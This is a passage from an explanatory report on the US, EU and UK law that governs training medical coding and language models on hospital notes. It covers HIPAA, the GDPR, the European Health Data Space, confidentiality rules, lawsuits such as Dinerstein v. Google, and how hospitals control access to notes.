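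When the contract ends, the vendor must, if feasible, return or destroy all the PHI it still holds "in any form". The rule text does not mention trained models. A classifier that outputs only codes probably contains nothing a regulator would call a copy of a note. A language model is harder to judge, because one that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Yale New Haven Health records reproduced names, dates and places from them. Keeping such a model could amount to keeping PHI. If the vendor could not remove the notes from the model, it would have to keep protecting them and use them only for the purposes that made removal infeasible, which in practice would probably mean retiring the model.

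A well-drafted contract can settle in advance how notes may be used. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises hospitals to define data ownership, permitted uses, retention and limits on reuse, and to trace how data enter, move through and leave an AI system. For a coding model, the contract should also specify who keeps the model and whether the vendor may continue to use it.

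### The vendor improves a product for other hospitals

Suppose the vendor now wants to add Ms Calloway's original summary to the training data for a model it sells nationwide. HIPAA does not directly address this, but the vendor could try to rely on several provisions.

Data aggregation is probably the most promising option. A contract can allow a vendor to combine PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' health care operations. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) lists this first among four ways to use PHI in AI tools. If ten hospitals let a vendor combine their notes and all ten use the resulting model, each gets better coding for its own operations. Selling the model to an eleventh hospital that contributed no notes is harder to justify, because the definition of data aggregation covers only the contributing hospitals' operations. Whether training a model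 counts as a "data analysis" is also debatable.

A contract can also let a vendor use PHI when necessary for its own "proper management and administration". The rule pairs this permission with one for meeting the vendor's legal responsibilities, which suggests that it covers running the company rather than building products. A software company might argue that improving its software is part of managing its business, but under that reading it would be hard to identify a commercial use that the permission excluded.

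The vendor might instead call the work research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine called whether developing AI meets this definition a question of "paramount importance". A coding model learns patterns that hold beyond one hospital, but a company that keeps the model secret adds little to general knowledge. Even if the work were research, the vendor would need patients' authorisation, a waiver or a limited data set.

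Law firms that have written about the issue advise caution, though their opinions are not rulings. Morgan Lewis (2026) argues that organisations cannot rely on PHI to train a general-purpose model, even if they first used it for treatment, payment or operations. In its view, training on PHI requires a closed system, appropriate permissions and a plan for destroying the data. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article about AI in health care, is less categorical, saying that training a vendor's commercial model "will not necessarily fall within" the permitted categories.

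The text of the rule seems to support the strict view when the vendor sells the model to hospitals that contributed nothing. A model shared only among the contributing hospitals is easier to defend. Either way, a vendor cannot use PHI for product improvement if its contract does not allow this.

### De-identifying the notes first

The vendor can avoid this dispute by training on de-identified notes. Under HIPAA, creating de-identified data is one of a hospital's health care operations, and a hospital can give PHI to a business associate to de-identify even if only the business associate will use the result.

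The vendor still needs the hospital's permission to de-identify the notes. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information* considers an organisation that exchanges health records on behalf of hospitals and wants to de-identify some of them for its own purposes. According to the answer, reproduced by the compliance company Accountable, de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, so the organisation can do it only to the extent its contract allows. It may then use the de-identified data for any purpose, subject to other laws.

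One sentence in a contract can therefore determine whether Ms Calloway's summary is used to train a national product, and HIPAA does not require either company to ask her permission.

Notes count as de-identified only if they meet the legal standard. De-identification tools miss identifiers in many notes, so a vendor that relied only on such a tool to satisfy Safe Harbor could be training on thousands of notes that are still protected health information. Expert Determination may suit large collections of notes better, because the expert can take a low rate of missed identifiers into account when judging the overall risk of re-identification.

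The alternative is to ask patients to authorise the vendor's use of their PHI. *From Algorithm to Exam Room* calls this approach "hit-or-miss".

### When does sharing become selling?

HIPAA bans the sale of PHI unless the patient signs an authorisation stating that the hospital will receive payment. A sale is any disclosure for which a hospital or business associate directly or indirectly receives something of value from the recipient in exchange for the PHI. When HHS issued this rule in 2013, it said that benefits in kind count as well as money.

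The table applies the ban to arrangements that a hospital might make without patients' authorisation.

| Arrangement | Is it a sale of PHI? |
|---|---|
| The hospital pays a vendor to train a coding model on its original notes | No, because the vendor is working for the hospital |
| A developer pays the hospital for original notes to build its own product | Yes |
| A vendor gives the hospital a discount for the right to build its own product from original notes | Probably, because the discount is an indirect payment |
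| A university pays the cost of preparing and sending a limited data set for research | No |
| A university pays more than that cost | Yes |
| A developer pays the hospital for de-identified notes | No, because the notes are no longer PHI |

A hospital can therefore recover only its costs when it supplies a limited data set for research, but it can charge whatever the market will pay for the same notes once it has also removed the towns, the exact dates and the other items on the Safe Harbor list. This gives hospitals a financial reason to treat notes as de-identified even when there is some doubt.

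### A university trains a model for research

HIPAA's research rules apply regardless of who pays for the work. The most direct route is to ask each patient for written authorisation. The form must describe the information specifically and identify who may disclose it and who may receive it. The hospital generally cannot make treatment depend on a signature. Patients can withdraw their authorisation in writing, but this does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it, so probably no one would have to retrain a finished model. Contacting 100,000 former patients would be expensive, and those who replied might not be typical.

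An institutional review board or a privacy board can waive authorisation. A privacy board must include at least one person with no ties to the hospital or the researchers, and members with a conflict of interest cannot take part. Before granting a waiver, the board must find that:

- the research poses no more than a minimal risk to patients' privacy, based on plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and on written assurances against improper reuse
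- the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without PHI

The last condition is hard for coding research to meet, because researchers have already trained many coding models on MIMIC's de-identified notes. A board could reasonably ask why a new project needs identifiable notes. A good answer would be that the project measures how much de-identification reduces coding accuracy.

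Researchers can also look through notes to plan a study, as long as they remove no PHI from the hospital. They don't need authorisation or a waiver to study the records of patients who have died, but they must assure the hospital that they need the information and will use it only for research on the dead. A hospital might train a first model on these records, but patients who have died are older and sicker than average, so the model could do poorly on routine cases.

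Under HIPAA, a limited data set requires a data use agreement but not authorisation or a waiver. It keeps full dates, so researchers can follow an illness over time. The hospital still has to find every name and record number in the free text, so missed identifiers are a problem here too. The agreement must ban re-identification, name who may use the data, and require recipients to report any use it does not allow.

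HIPAA does not restrict research on fully de-identified notes, though a university may have its own requirements.

### Addiction treatment records

The federal rules in 42 CFR Part 2 give extra protection to records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders. In a general hospital, such a programme is usually a dedicated addiction unit or staff whose main job is treating these disorders. Part 2 does not cover a surgical ward's discharge summary just because it mentions heavy drinking.

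HHS amended Part 2 in 2024 and gave programmes until 16 February 2026 to comply. A patient can now sign one consent covering all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and a hospital that receives records under this consent can mostly handle them under HIPAA. Part 2 still generally requires consent for these purposes, though, which HIPAA does not. A hospital that wants to train a billing model on its addiction unit's notes therefore has to check which patients have signed.

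Part 2 also allows disclosures for research without consent if the researchers meet conditions such as HIPAA's, and it now uses HIPAA's standard for de-identification. Even when a patient has consented to the use of their records for operations, Part 2 restricts using those records against the patient in legal proceedings. A hospital that mixes Part 2 notes with others in one training set needs to track which notes Part 2 covers.

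### California's rules on de-identified patient data

HIPAA largely stops applying once notes are de-identified. If an ordinary software company buys the Safe Harbor version of Ms Calloway's summary and works out who she is, it may not have violated HIPAA, because the law does not generally cover such companies.

California closed some of this gap in 2020 with a law, AB 713. It prohibits anyone from re-identifying, or trying to re-identify, de-identified patient data except for certain purposes, including treatment, public health and research that follows the federal rules for protecting human subjects. The holder of the data can also hire someone to test how well the de-identification works, as long as the contract bans any other use. A hospital could use this exception to commission a simulated attack on its own notes.

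The law also regulates contracts to sell or license such data when at least one party lives or does business in California. The contract must state that the data include de-identified patient information, prohibit re-identification, and bar the buyer from passing the data on unless the next recipient accepts restrictions at least as strict. Because many technology companies do business in California, these terms affect hospitals in other states too. The law does not prevent sales or give patients a say in them.

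### Notes that go abroad

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern". As issued, it listed China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts transfers to many companies whose owners are in those countries and to people who live or work there.

For health data, the rule applies to collections covering more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data are de-identified or encrypted. The rule can therefore cover notes that HIPAA no longer protects. MIMIC-IV is far above the threshold.

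The rule prohibits selling or licensing such a collection to a developer in China. If the buyer is in another foreign country, the contract must forbid it from passing the data on to a country of concern. A hospital may hire a Chinese company to label notes, or an engineer who lives in China to work on them, only if the hospital meets federal security requirements. The rule exempts some activities, including work done under federal grants and contracts.

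The rule can also apply to trained models. In one of its examples, a chatbot trained on Americans' health data can reproduce that data when prompted. A company that knowingly licenses the chatbot to people covered by the rule may be giving them prohibited access. A language model that repeats passages from its training notes could pose the same problem for a coding vendor with customers abroad, but a classifier that outputs only codes probably would not.

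### Dinerstein v. Google

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which is enforced mainly by HHS. Those who object to the use of their records therefore have to rely on other laws, such as contract, consumer protection and privacy law.

Matt Dinerstein sued the University of Chicago and Google in 2019 over the sharing of patient records. The university had given Google the records of adult patients treated between 2010 and mid-2016 so that Google could develop models to predict medical events. The university had removed names and other direct identifiers, and it said it had also removed identifying details from the free-text notes included in the records. But the records kept the dates of care, so they did not satisfy HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard.

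Dinerstein, who had stayed at the university's hospital twice in 2015, sued on behalf of a proposed class of patients. He argued that Google could identify patients by comparing the dates with location data from their phones. He also argued that the university had sold PHI by exchanging it for a licence to use the models Google trained.

In 2020 a federal district judge accepted that the licence could plausibly count as payment for PHI, but dismissed the case, in part because Dinerstein had not shown the financial loss that his contract claims required. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit appeals court ended the case because it found that he had suffered no concrete injury and therefore had no standing to sue in federal court. Dinerstein did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's agreement with the university forbade it from identifying patients. The court did not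 decide whether the transfer complied with HIPAA, and no court certified the class.

The ruling makes a contractual ban on re-identification valuable to a hospital, because the ban helped defeat the claim that patients were at risk. Under it, patients may need evidence that someone identified them, which few could obtain. State courts have their own rules on standing, so a similar case might get further there.

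### The suits over recorded visits

Newer lawsuits concern AI scribes, which record a patient's conversation with a clinician and draft a note from it. On 8 April 2026, patients filed a proposed class action in California against two health care organisations that use a scribe made by Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. The law firm Alston & Bird says the main claims in a suit over Abridge recordings are violations of federal and Californian wiretapping laws and of California's medical confidentiality act. A suit in Pittsburgh relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, O'Brien (2026) reported in November in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. The complaint in another case over recorded visits does not allege any HIPAA violation, according to HIPAA Journal.

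The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is more relevant to coding models because it also concerns training. According to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), a mother identified as Jane Doe alleges in a federal complaint that the hospital used Abridge to record her children's visits without meaningful informed consent. Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this. Her two children's care included mental health services. She seeks damages and a court order stopping the hospital from using the tool.

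A hospital spokesperson told Van Alstin's publication that "we strongly dispute the allegations in this lawsuit" and described the hospital's technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant.

As of late November 2026, the class appears to be proposed rather than certified. Van Alstin writes that the case has been "awarded class-action status", but this is probably a mistake. A federal judge has to certify a class, which normally takes months of argument, and WHIO reported only that the mother had filed a class action.

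If the case proceeds, the contract between the hospital and Abridge could be important because it might show whether Abridge was allowed to use recordings for its own products and whether it had to de-identify them first. The alleged training may also matter more in Ohio than it would in California or Pennsylvania, because Ohio generally requires only one person's consent to record a private conversation, and the clinician could give it. California and Pennsylvania generally require consent from everyone in the conversation.

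If a vendor trained a coding model on Ms Calloway's discharge summary, she would have to rely on contract, consumer protection or medical privacy law. Wiretapping laws would not help her, because nobody recorded a conversation. In federal court, like Dinerstein, she would have difficulty showing that the training had harmed her.

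## What do European and British rules require?

Under the GDPR, anyone who trains a coding model on identifiable notes in the European Union needs both a legal basis for using personal data and an exception to the ban on using health data. Neither has to be the patient's consent. A hospital can usually find both for a model it uses itself, but a company building its own product will struggle to find an exception. From 2029, companies will also be able to apply to public bodies for access to hospital notes. The United Kingdom has the same two requirements and a separate duty of confidentiality.

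### Two permissions

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases. The most relevant here are consent, a public task set out in law, and legitimate interests, though public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. Article 9 also bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

| Who trains the model | Likely legal basis (Article 6) | Likely exception (Article 9) |
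|---|---|---|
| Public hospital, for its own coding | Public task | Managing health care services |
| Private hospital, for its own coding | Legitimate interests | Managing health care services |
| University, for research | Public task or legitimate interests | Scientific research |
| Company, on a hospital's instructions | The hospital's | The hospital's |
| Company, for its own product | Legitimate interests | Scientific research if the work qualifies, otherwise explicit consent |

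Article 9 applies to a discharge summary even when much of it is not medical. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, repeats this point in its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The mentions of the ladder and the boatyard in Ms Calloway's summary therefore get the same protection as her diagnosis of Wilson's disease.

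The exceptions for managing health care and for research both depend on EU or national law, and Article 9 lets each country add its own conditions for health data. The same project can therefore be lawful in one member state and not in another.

### A hospital training its own model

A European hospital would have collected Ms Calloway's notes to treat her and bill for her care. Training a model is a further purpose that must be compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which the hospital collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the patient, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Most of these factors favour a model that helps the hospital code its own records, though the sensitivity of the notes counts against it.

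The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, if the researchers follow the regulation's safeguards. They must use no more data than they need and, wherever the research allows, work with data that no longer identify patients. The hospital still needs an Article 9 exception to use health data for research.

The hospital must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses health data on a large scale. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures to reduce them. For a coding model, it should cover the notes, the codes and the trained model. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

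### A company training a product

A company that follows only a hospital's instructions when training a model is a processor, the European counterpart of a business associate, and works under the hospital's permissions. If it reuses the notes for its own product, it becomes a controller and needs its own permissions.

For the legal basis, a company would probably turn to legitimate interests. The EDPB describes a three-step test:

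1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The company must need the data, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.
3. The patients' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

Building a better coding product would probably pass the first step. The second is harder to pass now that large prompted models have begun to approach the accuracy of trained classifiers, because a company has to explain why prompting isn't enough. It can still argue that it needs training to get better results on common codes or to match local coding habits. At the third step, authorities consider what patients would reasonably expect, and few patients would expect a software company to train on their discharge summaries. Patients also have a right to object when a company relies on this legal basis.

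A company that passes all three steps still needs an Article 9 exception, and none of the ten covers a purely commercial interest. The research exception can apply to private companies because the GDPR's preamble describes research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A study of how well models code rare diseases would have a good claim to this exception, and a stronger one than routine retraining of a product on each month's notes.

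### Denmark and France

Danish law requires neither patient consent nor ethical approval for registry studies, which can include research on hospital notes. Edin and colleagues conducted such a study using the records of 2.6 million people treated in two Danish regions between 2006 and 2016. The data protection agency, the health data authority and the patient safety authority approved the work. The researchers trained their model on the raw text of the notes, and their published preparation steps do not include de-identification.

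Two of the project's researchers, including the lead author, work for Corti, which sells medical coding software, and a public fund for industrial doctorates paid part of the cost. Danish law generally bars anyone from reusing data processed for research for other purposes, so approval for the study would not allow Corti to put the notes into a product. Whether a company may sell a model trained in such a study is a separate question that depends partly on whether the model contains personal data.

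France is stricter about who may start using personal health data. An organisation must either follow one of the frameworks published by the regulator, the CNIL, or get the CNIL's authorisation. The CNIL processed 539 applications for authorisation in 2025.

### The fine on Cegedim Santé

Cegedim Santé, a French company, sells software that about 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres use to manage appointments, records and prescriptions. It gave some doctors a discount for joining an "observatory" that collected data about their patients, and its clients used the data for studies and statistics. By March 2021, one of the Cegedim group's databases held 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes, according to *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

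The records had no names but included year of birth, sex, occupation group, diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and sick leave. Each patient of a given doctor also had a fixed code, so the company could link the patient's visits to that doctor. The company considered the data anonymous and had not asked for authorisation.

On 5 September 2024, the CNIL fined the company €800,000. The CNIL's *Health data* (2024) summarises the case, and the full decision, *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), gives the reasoning. The CNIL first considered whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer new facts about them, three questions that European authorities have used since 2014. The fixed code made it possible to single people out. This did not settle the matter, because the company could still have shown that the risk of re-identification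 was negligible.

The CNIL therefore looked at what someone could do with the data in practice. Its investigator used a small extract to trace part of the medical care of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness, quickly and with only Excel and the company's own list of codes. The investigator did not name the child, but the CNIL pointed out that the legal test is whether a person is identifiable, so nobody has to prove an actual identification.

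Cegedim Santé objected that a matching record doesn't necessarily identify a person, because several people may share the known details and a searcher can't be sure that the person is in the database. This is a fair objection to the demonstration with the child's records, which showed that a record was distinctive but didn't link it to a name. But the company held a table linking the doctors' codes to their names, and until 2022 it collected a code for the region. Someone who knew which doctor a child saw would have far fewer records to search. The company replied that a separate team kept the table on an isolated computer.

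It also lacked evidence, because it had not assessed the risk for the data that the CNIL inspected. Its October 2023 analysis covered only data collected after it had removed some details in 2022.

The fine also covered a second breach. When a participating doctor viewed a patient's insurance reimbursement history, the software automatically copied it into the patient's file, and the company collected it.

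Cegedim Santé and two related companies that the CNIL had also fined appealed, but France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected all three appeals on 13 February 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*. In its summary, the Conseil d'État (2026) said that pseudonymised data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant because identifying someone is unachievable in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The court noted that the risk was especially high for patients on rare treatments, according to Inside Privacy's *France's highest administrative court upholds CNIL's standard on anonymization*. Ms Calloway is one such patient because she takes trientine for Wilson's disease.

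A later case tested whether *EDPS v SRB* had weakened this standard. IQVIA, a health data company, argued that the ruling made its French data anonymous. The CNIL disagreed and fined it €5 million in May 2026, partly for breaking the conditions of its authorisations. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) gives much the same reasons for rejecting this argument as in the Cegedim case: a fixed code for each patient, detailed data, and the possibility of matching the data with public sources.

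Training sets for coding models often share these features. MIMIC-IV also gives each patient a fixed number, and its discharge summaries are more detailed than Cegedim Santé's records. A company training on similar notes in France should assume they are personal data. Removing the patient numbers would make admissions harder to link, but a single summary can still describe a distinctive patient.

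### When is a trained model anonymous?

If a trained model contains no personal data, its owner can sell or share it without applying the GDPR to the model itself. The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data always meet this condition. The EDPB said they do not, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities must therefore assess each model separately.

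A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

Whether a model is anonymous depends on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. The requirement covers every person, so a low average risk isn't enough if a few patients remain exposed. A model built to answer questions about particular people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

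The developer has to provide the evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at:

- how the developer chose the data and removed unnecessary personal details
- whether training used methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy
- what tests the developer ran, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data
- records of the design, including the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters, and any impact assessment

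No item on the list is decisive. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attack that was tested. Authorities may demand less testing for a model that only a hospital's employees can use than for one that anybody can download. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective measures, an authority can conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

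### Applying the test to coding models

A classifier that outputs only codes is the easier case because it can't reproduce the text of a note. The main difficulty is membership inference, which the EDPB lists among the risks to assess. Sarkar and colleagues' attack on a coding classifier worked, but it required the patient's note and examples of the model's outputs. A hospital could argue that an outsider is unlikely to have either.

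That argument is weaker if the hospital publishes the model's parameters, because the assessment must consider direct access to the model, and anyone who downloads it can study every probability. Rare codes are the most likely source of leaks, because their parameters depend on so few patients. A developer could drop these codes, which would lower micro-F1 only slightly but make the model useless for those diseases. On present evidence, a classifier used only inside a hospital could plausibly pass the test. To pass, a published classifier would need results from attacks on individual patients, which researchers have rarely reported.

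A language model is more likely to fail the test for anonymity. The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on identifiable Yale records reproduced names and dates, so it would clearly not be anonymous. Training on de-identified notes removes most names, but a model might still repeat "58-year-old ferry pilot" beside "Wilson's disease". The developer would have to show that the model does not output such passages or that they do not identify anyone. Filters that block copied text help prevent extraction through queries, but not by someone who has the model's parameters.

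The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, but that probably includes nearly every model trained on detailed discharge summaries.

### If the training data were used unlawfully

A data protection authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data, or order some or all of it deleted. It can also order the model deleted if that is proportionate, though retraining without the unlawful data may be enough. The EDPB distinguishes three situations, which are applied here to a coding model.

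| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | The authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful; an order to delete the data can stop that use |
| The model contains personal data, and a hospital gets it from the developer | The hospital must have checked, in suitable detail, whether the developer trained it lawfully |
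| The developer trained unlawfully but made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the breach should not affect its later use, but the authority can still punish the training |

A hospital that buys a coding model should ask where the notes came from and whether any court or authority has found a breach. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the declaration does not prove compliance.

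The last row gives developers a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous, so the standard of evidence matters. National law can also be stricter. Under Italy's data protection code, for example, nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules.

### The European Health Data Space

Regulation 2025/327 (European Union, 2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, which creates a new route to hospital records. Each member state must appoint at least one health data access body, which is a public body that decides who may reuse health data. Hospitals must supply the data that body requests. National access systems can continue alongside the new one.

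The regulation covers free-text notes, because it requires hospitals to make data from electronic health records available and its preamble lists free text as one possible format. It also covers reimbursement claims, so a developer could request both the notes and the codes.

Training algorithms is also an allowed purpose, but only as part of scientific research that contributes to public health or health technology assessment, or ensures high-quality and safe care. The research must aim to benefit users such as patients, health professionals or health administrators. A model that improves disease statistics should qualify, but one built only to raise a hospital's income is less likely to, even though hospital administrators would benefit from it.

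The regulation bans several uses of the data:

- decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums
- discrimination in job offers
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons
- activities that conflict with national ethical rules

### From application to trained model

A developer applies to the access body for a permit, naming the people who will see the data and explaining the purpose, the safeguards and the computing power needed. The developer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, but the regulation provides the safeguards that Article 9 of the GDPR requires. The body must supply anonymised data if they are good enough for the purpose. Anonymised notes rarely will be, so developers will probably have to justify using pseudonymised ones.

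The body has three months to decide on a complete application, the hospital has three months to hand over the notes, and the body has two more to make them available. The process could take eight months, or 14 if the body uses the standard extensions. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more.

The developer never receives a copy of the notes. Training takes place in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that only people named in the permit can enter and that logs what they do. They may download only non-personal data, and the access body checks each download. They should therefore not be able to download a model that could repeat identifiable passages, so in practice whether a model can leave the environment depends on the test for anonymous models. The regulation does not explain how the access body should check a model with a billion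 parameters.

Trying to re-identify a patient, taking personal data out of the environment, or using the data for a banned purpose can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, so if a body had approved a ten-year project before Ms Calloway opted out, her notes could stay in it. Countries may also let public bodies, and organisations working for them, use opted-out patients' records for important public purposes, but only if they can't get the data another way in time.

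The rules apply in stages. These are the dates in the regulation as the EU adopted it.

| From 26 March | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The regulation's general provisions; by this date, countries must name their access bodies and the Commission must set security requirements for the secure environments |
| 2029 | Permits, secure access and the opt-out for most data, including hospital notes and claims; exchange of patient summaries and prescriptions for care |
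| 2031 | Reuse of genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories; exchange of discharge reports, scans and test results for care |
| 2035 | Rules that let non-EU countries join the cross-border network |

### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

The UK GDPR keeps the two permissions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also states that scientific research can be commercial, which helps companies that do genuine research. British patients are also protected by the common law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed long before data protection law. Under this duty, someone who receives information in confidence, such as a doctor, generally may not disclose it or use it for another purpose without permission. Any use of patients' notes must separately comply with both data protection law and the duty of confidentiality.

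A hospital can use confidential notes if the patient agrees, if the law requires or permits it, or if there is an overriding public interest. Doctors usually rely on implied consent to share notes with colleagues treating the same patient, but implied consent does not easily cover software development. In 2017, the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, had concluded that implied consent was not an appropriate basis for the testing.

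In England and Wales, the alternative to consent is approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. It lifts the duty of confidentiality for a specific medical purpose, which can include research or managing health services. Applicants must show that the work is in the interests of patients or the public and that neither consent nor anonymised data would be practicable. The independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on each application. The Health Research Authority decides research applications, and the health secretary decides all others. Approved projects must still comply with data protection law.

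A university would have a reasonable case for using identifiable notes to measure how much de-identification reduces coding accuracy, but a company would not have one if it could do its work with de-identified notes.

Patients in England can also register a national data opt-out, which stops the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It normally applies even when a project has section 251 approval. It does not apply to data that count as anonymous, so an English hospital that properly anonymised Ms Calloway's summary could share it even if she had opted out. The European opt-out covers more, because it also applies to pseudonymised data.

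English confidentiality law has allowed companies to use anonymised patient information since at least 1999, when the Court of Appeal held in *Source Informatics* that pharmacists did not breach confidentiality by selling prescription data without patients' names. France later fined Cegedim Santé for a similar business, and a British company today would have to satisfy both confidentiality law and the UK GDPR's test of whether anyone could identify the patients.

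### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's future health events from earlier ones. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a national version on de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. The data were coded events rather than free-text notes, and included GP records, hospital visits and vaccinations from late 2018 to the end of 2023. Training took place inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the project was limited to research related to COVID-19.

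The dispute was mainly about the GP records, which NHS England began collecting centrally in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. The Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, said nobody had consulted it about the project. It questioned whether permission to use the records for pandemic research covered training such a model, and asked NHS England to pause the work and refer it to the data protection regulator. The answer mattered to GPs because they are legally responsible for their patients' records.

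NHS England paused the project within weeks while its data protection officer reviewed it. The agency defended the project's privacy protections, and supporters could point out that the records never left the secure environment. It is unclear whether the review has finished or training has resumed.

Because Foresight's data covered almost the whole population, learning that someone was in the training set would reveal almost nothing about them. The relevant risk is that the model could disclose a particular person's diagnosis. De-identification and secure access both reduce that risk, but neither addresses the GPs' objection about purpose. That objection would be stronger if a developer wanted to train a billing model on the same GP records, because billing has no obvious connection with pandemic research.

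## How do hospitals and data holders control access, and what say do patients have?

Hospitals and other data holders usually approve each project and each user before they release notes for training. Users then either download the notes and promise to follow certain rules, or work on a computer system that the data holder controls. A controlled system makes it much harder to match notes with other data, but a model trained there can still contain information about patients after users export it. Patients seldom decide whether a hospital uses their notes, though some can opt out and a few sit on the committees that approve projects.

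### One request, from application to deletion

Suppose a university team asks Ms Calloway's hospital for 100,000 discharge summaries and their codes to train a coding model. The request might go through eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team explains what the model is for and who will use it | Uses that patients would not accept | The team may change its plans later |
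| Review | A review board or access committee approves or rejects the project | Projects with little benefit or weak safeguards | The members see the plan, not what the team does afterwards |
| Choice of data | The hospital leaves out patients and details the team doesn't need | Needless exposure | The remaining notes can still describe distinctive patients |
| De-identification check | Staff read a sample of the cleaned notes | Names and numbers that the software often misses | Rare misses, and details such as "ferry pilot" |
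| Agreement | The university and the researchers sign terms of use | Carelessness, and misuse by people who fear penalties | Breaches that nobody detects |
| Place of work | The hospital decides where the notes will be stored and analysed | Copying, and matching with other data | What researchers read and remember |
| Output check | Staff examine each file before it leaves | Patient details in tables, examples or models | Information hidden in a model's parameters |
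| End of project | The hospital closes the accounts, and the team deletes its copies | Forgotten copies | Undeclared copies, and models already released |

A review board mainly considers whether research treats its subjects ethically, while an access committee decides whether a particular team should get particular data. Patients can sit on either. Ford and colleagues describe a patient-led committee at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, that reviews every application to use the trust's research database, CRIS. The committee reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential. Applicants who want notes to develop language software must state how much text they need, what kind, where they will process it, which methods they will use and how long they will keep it. Developers have built more than 100 such programs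 with CRIS, so a demanding procedure need not prevent this work.

Choosing which data to share deserves as much care as de-identifying it. Researchers at DataLoch, a Scottish data service, searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals for personal details that could compromise a patient's privacy. Some details, such as a divorce, would not identify anyone on their own, but the risk of identification grew when the researchers had several records for the same patient. Members of the public at the project's workshops thought children's ages were too detailed to share unless the research needed them.

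The team training the coding model could therefore ask for one summary per patient and leave out the family history. It would still need some social details, because some ICD codes record circumstances such as homelessness or living alone.

### Downloading notes under an agreement

MIMIC is the main example of access by download. Researchers take a course on research with human subjects, get PhysioNet's approval as users and sign an agreement. They can then download the data or analyse it on a cloud service, which MIT recommends.

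Under PhysioNet's licence, users may not try to identify any person or institution in the data or give anyone else access. They must keep the data secure, keep their training certificates up to date and use the data only for lawful scientific research. Users who find something that might identify a patient must report where it is. Those who publish results must put their code in a repository open to other researchers. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

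This arrangement has made coding research much easier to check, because different teams can test their models on the same notes. It also gives PhysioNet a steady supply of users who may notice identifiers left in the notes. But PhysioNet cannot watch what happens on a user's own computer. If 1,000 people held copies and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of losing or misusing theirs, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

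The MIMIC licence's ban on identifying patients has no exception for safety testing, so researchers may not test how many MIMIC patients an AI agent could name. California's law on de-identified data has an exception for such testing when it is done under contract.

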